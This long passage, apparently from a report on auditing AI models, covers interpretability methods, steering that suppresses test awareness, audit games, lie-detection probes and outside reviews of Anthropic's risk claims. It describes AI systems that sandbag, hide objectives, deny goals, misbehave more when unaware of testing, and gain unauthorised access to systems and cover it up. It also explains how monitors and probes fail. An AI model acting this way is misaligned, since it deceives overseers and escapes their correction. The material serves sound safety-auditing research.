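Suppose the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the mean is (0, 0), and the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.3). The squared error is 0.25 and the squared distance from the mean is 1, so the description explains 75 per cent of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, reached 60 to 80 per cent on three Claude models, so the descriptions lost 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

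This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries to limit this. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

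The most convincing result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they confirmed it independently of the method by finding examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

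Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the couplet about the rabbit, they changed every reference to the rhyme to point to a mouse, then used the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering vector. When the vector was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

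Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the background instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number. Steering with a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the model used the information about the reward, but the behaviour depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

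The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model was reading, at a substantial rate that did not fall as training continued. When the model reads a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the verbaliser might name a source that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a single striking phrase.

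These error rates cover only statements that somebody can check against the text. If a description says that the model wants to mislead its user, there is no passage to compare it with, and nobody knows whether such statements are wrong more or less often. The verbaliser might also make an inference that the activations do not contain, as an oracle can, and it may be unable to describe some information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might not be able to put the trigger into words even if other methods can detect it.

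Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text, too much for an auditor to read in full. Auditors have to choose a sample or look only at suspicious passages, so they can miss whatever happens elsewhere.

A simpler method, the Jacobian lens, uses a fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out words for the concepts a model represents. If a model has to name the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, the lens might show "Japan" at a middle layer, before the answer. The original lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A lens can still show irrelevant words,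 some of which the new version has to filter out, but it cannot produce a persuasive paragraph of invented detail.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Case studies usually describe successes, so they don't show how often a method works. Benchmarks give every method the same tasks. One such benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), tested whether methods could find the parts of a language model that carry out a task, and whether they could locate a given variable in its activations. Distributed alignment search, which looks for the right combination of activations, was best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's ordinary activations.

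This supports using a supervised method when an auditor has a precise hypothesis, such as that a loan model stores a debt ratio. It is less informative about searches for something unexpected, because the benchmark tells each method which variable to find. A good score can also be misleading, as with the supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions on five tasks where they could infer from the text what the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. The version for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably also do well on these tasks, so they can be used to compare versions of the autoencoder, but not to establish that an auditor needs to look at activations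 to get the answers.

Small changes in a test can affect the results as much as differences between methods. When the same researchers trained activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. An auditor who tries several wordings and reports only the best result will overstate what the oracle can do.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

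Behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model's good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers have examined this by finding how a model's activations change when it recognises a test, subtracting that change, and running the test again.

For Opus 4.6, researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. If the activations were (4, 1) with the statement and (3, 3) without it, the difference would be the vector (1, −2). Subtracting this vector from the model's activations should weaken its representation of being tested, and adding it should strengthen that representation. The researchers applied the vectors at every layer and generally kept the change to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations at the middle layer, because larger changes could make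 the model's answers incoherent.

In an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an increase in misaligned behaviour from 0 to 8 per cent.

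An increase of that size is unlikely to be due to chance if the test was reasonably large. Suppose the researchers ran the scenario 100 times with steering and 100 times without. If steering made no difference, all eight failures would occur in the steered runs only about once in 300 such experiments.

The experiment therefore shows that the steering changed something that had helped keep the score at zero. That is enough to reject the original score as a measure of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

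It is harder to show that steering changed only evaluation awareness. A model that stops representing emails as suspicious may also become less wary of manipulation, and could behave worse for that reason. Steering can also make a model worse in general. An auditor should look for results from the same test with random vectors of equal size, and for evidence that the steered model still performs ordinary tasks well. A more demanding comparison would use a vector for general suspicion, taken from examples unrelated to testing.

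The 8 per cent also does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in use. The emails remained artificial, few users put a model in a position to blackmail anyone, and steering puts a model in a state that ordinary inputs may never produce. Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests is unlikely to give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

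Anthropic ran similar experiments on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes those on Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later checked whether the steering had changed what it was meant to change. They took 50 random tokens from each response, described the activations at each token, and counted the response as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. In three of the nine alignment tests, stronger suppression steadily reduced both this measure and the model's explicit remarks about being tested. In the other six, both were near zero before any steering.

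If steering left the results on those six tests unchanged, that would be weak evidence that the model behaves well whether or not it detects a test, because little awareness was measured in the first place. The auditor would first need to show that the model can recognise these tests and that the steering stops it from doing so. One way is to train a copy of the model to behave well only when it recognises a test, then check whether the same steering makes the copy behave badly.

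The measure is useful for comparisons. It exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, reports rates of 26 per cent on a set of programming problems and under 1 per cent on conversations with real users. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering it away lowered the measure.

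But the figures do not measure the share of tests that the model recognised. With 50 descriptions for each transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The method can also miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model's own remarks showed this awareness more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention a test. Since the method can miss awareness that the model expresses openly, a low figure does not show that the model had no unspoken awareness.

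Later assessments suggest that the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour varies. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internals appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. An auditor therefore should not discard a model's test results merely because a probe can detect evaluation awareness, but should check whether the results change when researchers suppress that awareness.

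Anthropic has also used internals to interpret visible misconduct. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and the company's analysis indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it takes them. When a model deletes a file without permission, testers can observe the deletion, and evidence from the model's internals can help show whether it failed to recognise the prohibition or recognised it and went ahead. These two failures call for different remedies.

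### How researchers judge their own field

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example, because simple steering had worked better there than complex methods.

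The new approach relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for a goal that researchers cannot measure directly. *Balancing rigor and utility* broadly supports the approach but objects that the team does not explain how researchers would notice when a proxy stops tracking the real goal. This is a serious problem for auditors because a method might get better every year at finding faults that researchers planted in models without getting better at finding natural ones.

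Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had long aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but that over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. An auditor who needs a full explanation to support a claim should not expect one from current methods, though Lindsey doesn't argue that such an explanation is impossible.

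One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who see only outputs and written reasoning may therefore learn less from each new model. This strengthens the case for giving them access to activations, but it does not make the methods for reading activations more reliable.

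Another reason is that companies increasingly have to explain incidents. Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Investigators start with a transcript and want to know what led to a particular action. Current methods are better suited to this work than to certifying that a model will never do something, because investigators can form a hypothesis about one event and test it in several ways.

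The table compares the methods by the three strengths of claim set out earlier.

| Method | The information is present | The model uses it | The account is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Good evidence if the feature beats a suitable baseline | Only if steering or removing the feature changes the output | No, because of reconstruction error and missing concepts |
| Attribution graphs | Good evidence for the prompt studied | Good evidence for one output, if interventions confirm it | No; they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and only part of the mechanism |
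| Activation oracles | A lead, because the oracle may infer the answer itself | No evidence without an intervention | No; oracles can have blind spots |
| Natural language autoencoders | Fair evidence for recurring themes, weak for details | Good evidence if editing the description changes behaviour as predicted | No; descriptions lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variation |
| Jacobian lens | Fair evidence for concepts it can express as words | No evidence without an intervention | No |
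| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Needs a separate measure of awareness | Good evidence that whatever the steering changed affects behaviour | No; other signs of a test may remain |

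## Do auditors with access to internals find more?

Researchers use audit games to study whether the methods in the previous section uncover problems that testing alone would miss. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who have not been told about it try to find it. The first group can then score the auditors, which nobody can do for a commercial model whose faults are unknown.

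Extra access can let an auditor read the model's activations, modify the model (for example, by training it further), or search its training data, which doesn't require looking at activations. If an auditing game grants all three at once, we can't tell from the result which one helped.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

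Four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and one team happened to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the restricted team. The game also included no problem-free models, so it did not test whether the auditors would report a problem where there was none.

The training data may explain much of the success. In one of their training methods, taken from this game, Sheshadri and colleagues train a model on invented documents that describe the behaviour they want to plant. An auditor who can search such documents may find the hidden objective stated in plain words, without using interpretability. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats analysis of training data as a separate branch of auditing, with tools such as keyword search and clustering. The reported results compare auditors who had both the weights and the data with auditors who had neither.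 To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to add teams with only the weights and teams with only the data.

Most natural faults have no document that describes them. Researchers investigating Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies used descriptions of activations to work out what to look for and then the training data to confirm it, and each kind of access would have been less useful without the other.

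### Models that fail on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

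The blue team had the models' weights throughout, so the game compares methods rather than levels of access. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
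|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

To count as correct, the team had to give a sandbagging model at least 90 per cent and an innocent one at most 50 per cent. By this standard, it got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right in about 19 per cent of games, so the first result gives no sign of skill but does not show that the team did worse than guessing.

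In the first phase, the blue team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, which led it to misjudge Cedar and Yew. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked genuine, and the blue team declared it the only model fit for release. Yew was that weaker model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook Yew's poor results for sandbagging.

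The probes did better, giving Cedar raised deception scores on many tasks, a pattern no other model showed as consistently. But the double negatives also raised the scores, and the team could not tell by how much, so it did not trust the probes enough to act on them. When the team told Oak to sandbag, the probe's score did not rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe. Cedar's activations contained useful evidence, but the team had no good way to establish that it was reliable.

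Training the models worked best. The team took one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and trained the model under audit on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores then rose sharply on the tasks where it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do this for Oak's hacking tasks, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on hacking, and wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one correct hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

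Models that are not sandbagging can also improve with training. Baobab, one such model, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it. This matters much more when the audited claim is that a model does not sandbag than when the claim is that it lacks a dangerous ability. In the second case, the auditor can train the model and measure what it can do afterwards without determining why it did badly before. A developer could offer this through an interface that trains the model on the auditor's examples without revealing any weights.

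The method needs correct solutions, which an auditor may not have for open-ended research or dangerous tasks. Models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself when to fail. The game had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any method.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

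Human auditors are scarce, and the same person can't be used twice on the same model, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This lenient standard raises the success rates.

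Some of the tools query the model in unusual ways. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret instruction is", and lets the model continue. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue ordinary text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Each of these came in a plain version and one in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

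| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a prompt-writing model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a prompt-writing model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a prompt-writing model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped only with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker method to train the model not to confess, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger method, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

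The tools did harm by distracting the agent, even though it could have ignored them and still had its chat access. Models steered towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its limited effort on those confessions. In other runs, a tool surfaced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

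The comparison also partly reflects how much work went into each tool. The prompt-writing model could tailor its prompts to the agent's current suspicion, while the tools for reading activations used the same 50 general prompts each time. A model that favours one company may show no trace of this in its activations until a prompt mentions the company. These white-box tools did worse than these black-box ones, but that doesn't show that activations contain less information.

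When an interpretability tool finds more than chat alone, that proves little about the value of access to internals, because methods that don't use internals may do better. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed particular laws. On one group of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Prefilling and text completion, each used with the prompt-writing model, both found it in 15.

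Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which studied models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One had learned its user's gender, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave hints about a secret word. When the auditor, a smaller language model, asked directly, prefilling and user sampling revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. Reading activations helped too, but less. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. None of the methods did well on the secret word at first, because training had strongly suppressed it, but asking for it in another language helped.

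"Black-box" access in these experiments includes more than most customers get. Auditors can write the first words of the model's answer and remove the chat format, neither of which an ordinary chat window allows. An auditor negotiating access should ask for these functions specifically, because they reveal less of what the developer wants to keep secret than activations do and have often been more useful.

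### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who cannot get activations might ask for more queries instead, and Goyal and colleagues measured how far one can replace the other. They trained a small neural network to carry out an audit and varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many queries or transcripts it got, and its size, which represents the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the network saw only the audited model's output. Higher levels added scores or output probabilities, then activations, starting with the layer nearest the output. No level included weights, training data or permission to modify the model, so the study measures only the benefit of reading outputs and activations.

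| Audit task | Models audited | More access | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the auditor sees more than the output |
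| Detect a lie | Four language models | The layer nearest the output raises AUROC by 0.13 | Raises AUROC by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them |

The fairness result is unsurprising because the gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs. The auditors in the experiment had at most 100 queries. In the earlier lending example, comparing 50 decisions from each group would give a margin of error of about 19 points. An auditor with 10,000 decisions from each group would have even less to gain from activations.

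In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The small loan network shows how activations can help detect this. It gives the applicant with an income of 4 and 3 missed payments a score of −1 and rejects them. Suppose the bank wants the auditor to see an approval, so it runs the network on an applicant with an income of 3 and 2 missed payments and reports that response. Neither the approval nor the score of 1 looks unusual. But the reported activations are A = 1 and B = 1. When both are positive, their sum is the number of missed payments, so they imply 2 missed payments, while the application lists 3.

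That auditor knows the network's formulas, but the one in the experiment did not and had to learn from other models what a mismatch looks like. With outputs alone, it could only guess. Adding the score raised its AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing, and the first added 0.05, probably because the layer nearest the input retains the most information about the input. The final AUROC of 0.69, averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, is still far from reliable. An auditor with a copy of the weights could do much better by running the query and comparing the answers, if the copy matches the model in use.

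The third task used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by language models. Some of the models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. For Mistral's model, though, more transcripts could make up for the missing activations.

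These figures probably overstate the value of activations, because the black-box auditor was weak. It was a small network that received the question and reply as compressed word counts, from which it could not learn much about the world. A capable language model that read the same exchange could check whether the answer was true. The study therefore shows that activations beat a crude text classifier, but not how they compare with the best black-box method.

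The auditor also did much worse on kinds of lie that it had not trained on. With full access and all the data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model gave a wrong answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training transcripts slightly lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and more access lowered it for some of them, perhaps because the network had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor who suspects a model of lying seldom has thousands of labelled examples of that particular lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well the method would work in practice.

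The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, trained on synthetic data, so their results may not carry over to large models. The fairness figures come from contour plots that show how the resources trade off, and these plots use the best of 64 runs as measured on the test set. A real auditor could not pick that run without knowing the answers. The best of 64 results that vary only by chance will typically lie about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, picking the best one adds almost 0.05.

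Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together, for each kind of audit. This advice is good and fits the three results. The rates at which one can be traded for another are too specific to these experiments to put in a rule or a contract.

### Lies that a transcript cannot show

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple probes for deception have separated honest from deceptive answers by Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. But the probes respond partly to any text about deception, and in those tests the deception was visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning, so an auditor reading them would have noticed it without a probe.

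A 2025 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured what they call the black-to-white boost, which is how much better a monitor becomes when it is given a probe's scores as well as the transcript. This is the right comparison, because an auditor with activations has the transcript too. Suppose the monitor and the probe each catch 70 of 100 lies. The probe adds nothing if they catch the same 70, but it is very valuable if its 70 include 20 that the monitor missed. According to Goyal and colleagues, the study found only a weak advantage for white-box methods. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that the study's probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

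Activations could be more useful where the transcript alone cannot reveal a lie. But in Liars' Bench, which covers seven kinds of lie, every detector tested failed most often in those cases.

More recent probes have done better on such cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals. Two models might deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and one falsely, so nobody could tell from the text which was lying. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Earlier work by Cooney and co-authors had found probes ineffective in this setting, so when a white-box method fails, the reason may only be that the method is immature.

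The test was easier than an audit in one respect, because the researchers removed many doubtful cases. They kept only the lies that another model had flagged from the written reasoning, and only the honest denials that it had not flagged. A simpler method also worked as well as the researchers' axial probe, which reads activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. It needs output probabilities but no activations, so grey-box access would have been enough.

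Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. When the instructions said that the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials, with 2 per cent false alarms. When they said that the user had the free version, the probe caught only 2 per cent of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this setting. An auditor using a free account would see normal answers, and the probe would find almost nothing in the activations.

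### Planted and natural behaviours

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, usually with a little extra training on one subject. Such training can leave traces in the activations that look little like those of a natural fault. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, for example, white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Their advantage shrank after the researchers mixed ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training.

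Planting a hidden rule can also damage a model and make white-box tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The published versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. A tool that reads words from a model's middle layers tended to recover more of the rule where retraining had restored more of the model's general abilities.

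Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent audit 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Black-box auditing succeeded mainly where the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. This suggests that a bank's auditor should spend effort on activations when a factor seems to affect decisions but never appears in the stated reasons.

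Censored Chinese language models let researchers test ways of uncovering hidden knowledge without first training a model to hide it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

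The simplest method, which was among the best, was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes were somewhat worse on the larger Qwen model and about equal on the smaller one, but they needed much less computation. Sparse autoencoders did not clearly help. Modifying the model was again effective. After training on general examples of honesty, which did not mention the censored subjects, the smaller model revealed 73 per cent of the relevant facts over ten answers, up from 26 per cent.

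User sampling, which had exposed planted secrets more than 90 per cent of the time, made these models' answers less honest. So even the ranking of black-box tools changed when the researchers had not planted the behaviour themselves. The developers had still trained the censorship in deliberately, however, and the researchers knew which subjects to ask about. A fault that nobody intended, on a subject nobody has thought of, would be harder to find with any of these tools. An auditor who cites an audit game to support a method should therefore state how the researchers planted the behaviour, and whether anyone has tried the method on behaviour that researchers did not plant.

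## How have outside reviewers judged real claims with limited access?

Audits of real models, unlike audit games, have no answer key. Outsiders carried out two such reviews in 2026, both without studying a model's activations. One examined a company's claim that its models posed little risk, and the other examined how a company's AI agents behaved when they broke into another company's systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took part in both.

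### Anthropic's claim about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a low rating to the risk that the company's models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating was up from very low in February, and the report covers the period to 15 July. The assessment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

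Eight claims support the rating. One, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Several are about the models' aims, for example that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring the models that Anthropic's own staff use. If some of these claims fail, others may still support the rating. For example, a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, even if its aims are bad and nobody is monitoring it. A reviewer can therefore accept the rating while doubting most of the claims behind it.

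In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

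The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had less access than auditors have at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, where auditors can query the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

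The reviewers had to take Anthropic's word for everything else of substance in the report, including the test results and the descriptions of its monitoring. They could judge whether this evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether it was accurate or complete. If Anthropic had overlooked an incident, they could not have known from the report.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that the company at first overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.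 A company can thus give reviewers an incomplete record without meaning to, and in this case preparing data for an outsider exposed the gap.

The claim was also hard to audit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. The rating also does not meet ISAE 3000's requirement for reliable criteria, because two experts could read the same 100 pages about misalignment and easily disagree over whether the risk is low or very low. METR's conclusion is therefore better read as an informed judgement than as an assurance opinion.

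### Arguments from inability

METR agrees with Anthropic mainly because of an argument from inability. The argument is that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause a certain harm, so it will not cause that harm, whatever its aims.

An auditor can test a model's abilities from outside without having to show that it has no hidden aim, something interpretability methods cannot yet establish. If a model fails all 200 tasks that require an ability, the 3/n limit described earlier puts its success rate on such tasks below 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

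This only works if the model was not sandbagging. Sandbagging depends partly on ability, because the model has to recognise the tests that matter and fail them convincingly, without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. An auditor could test this ability by telling the model to sandbag, but a model that was already sandbagging could do this badly on purpose. The auditor therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The best available source is probably training the model on correct solutions, which exposed one of the sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's game.

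The auditor also has to test the model under conditions like those in which it could do harm. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the model completes each with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of the others. It completes the whole plan with a probability of

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

An auditor who watched 100 attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. But if a company runs 1,000 copies of the model and they all try, about six will succeed. The roughly 994 failures would give the company many chances to notice the attempts, so in this case the argument from inability also depends on monitoring.

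Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve. If the next model completes each step 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole plan about 35 per cent of the time, almost 60 times as often. Better tools or longer running times could have a similar effect without any change to the model. METR's conclusion covers models up to mid-July. Mythos 5.2 came later and, as noted earlier, needs less written reasoning to solve problems, so an auditor could not assume that it is as easy to monitor as the models METR considered.

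METR had used similar arguments before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because of their limited capabilities. For that review, METR also had written answers from Anthropic and interviews with staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, and several weeks of public use without a major incident added to its confidence. The case that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened during a test rather than in public use. It therefore does not contradict METR's reasoning, but it does show that the value of a clean record depends on how thoroughly people have searched for incidents.

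The clearest example is METR's (2026) review in May of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based only on the company's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not automate research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Black-box tests by an outsider were better evidence for this claim than information from inside the company.

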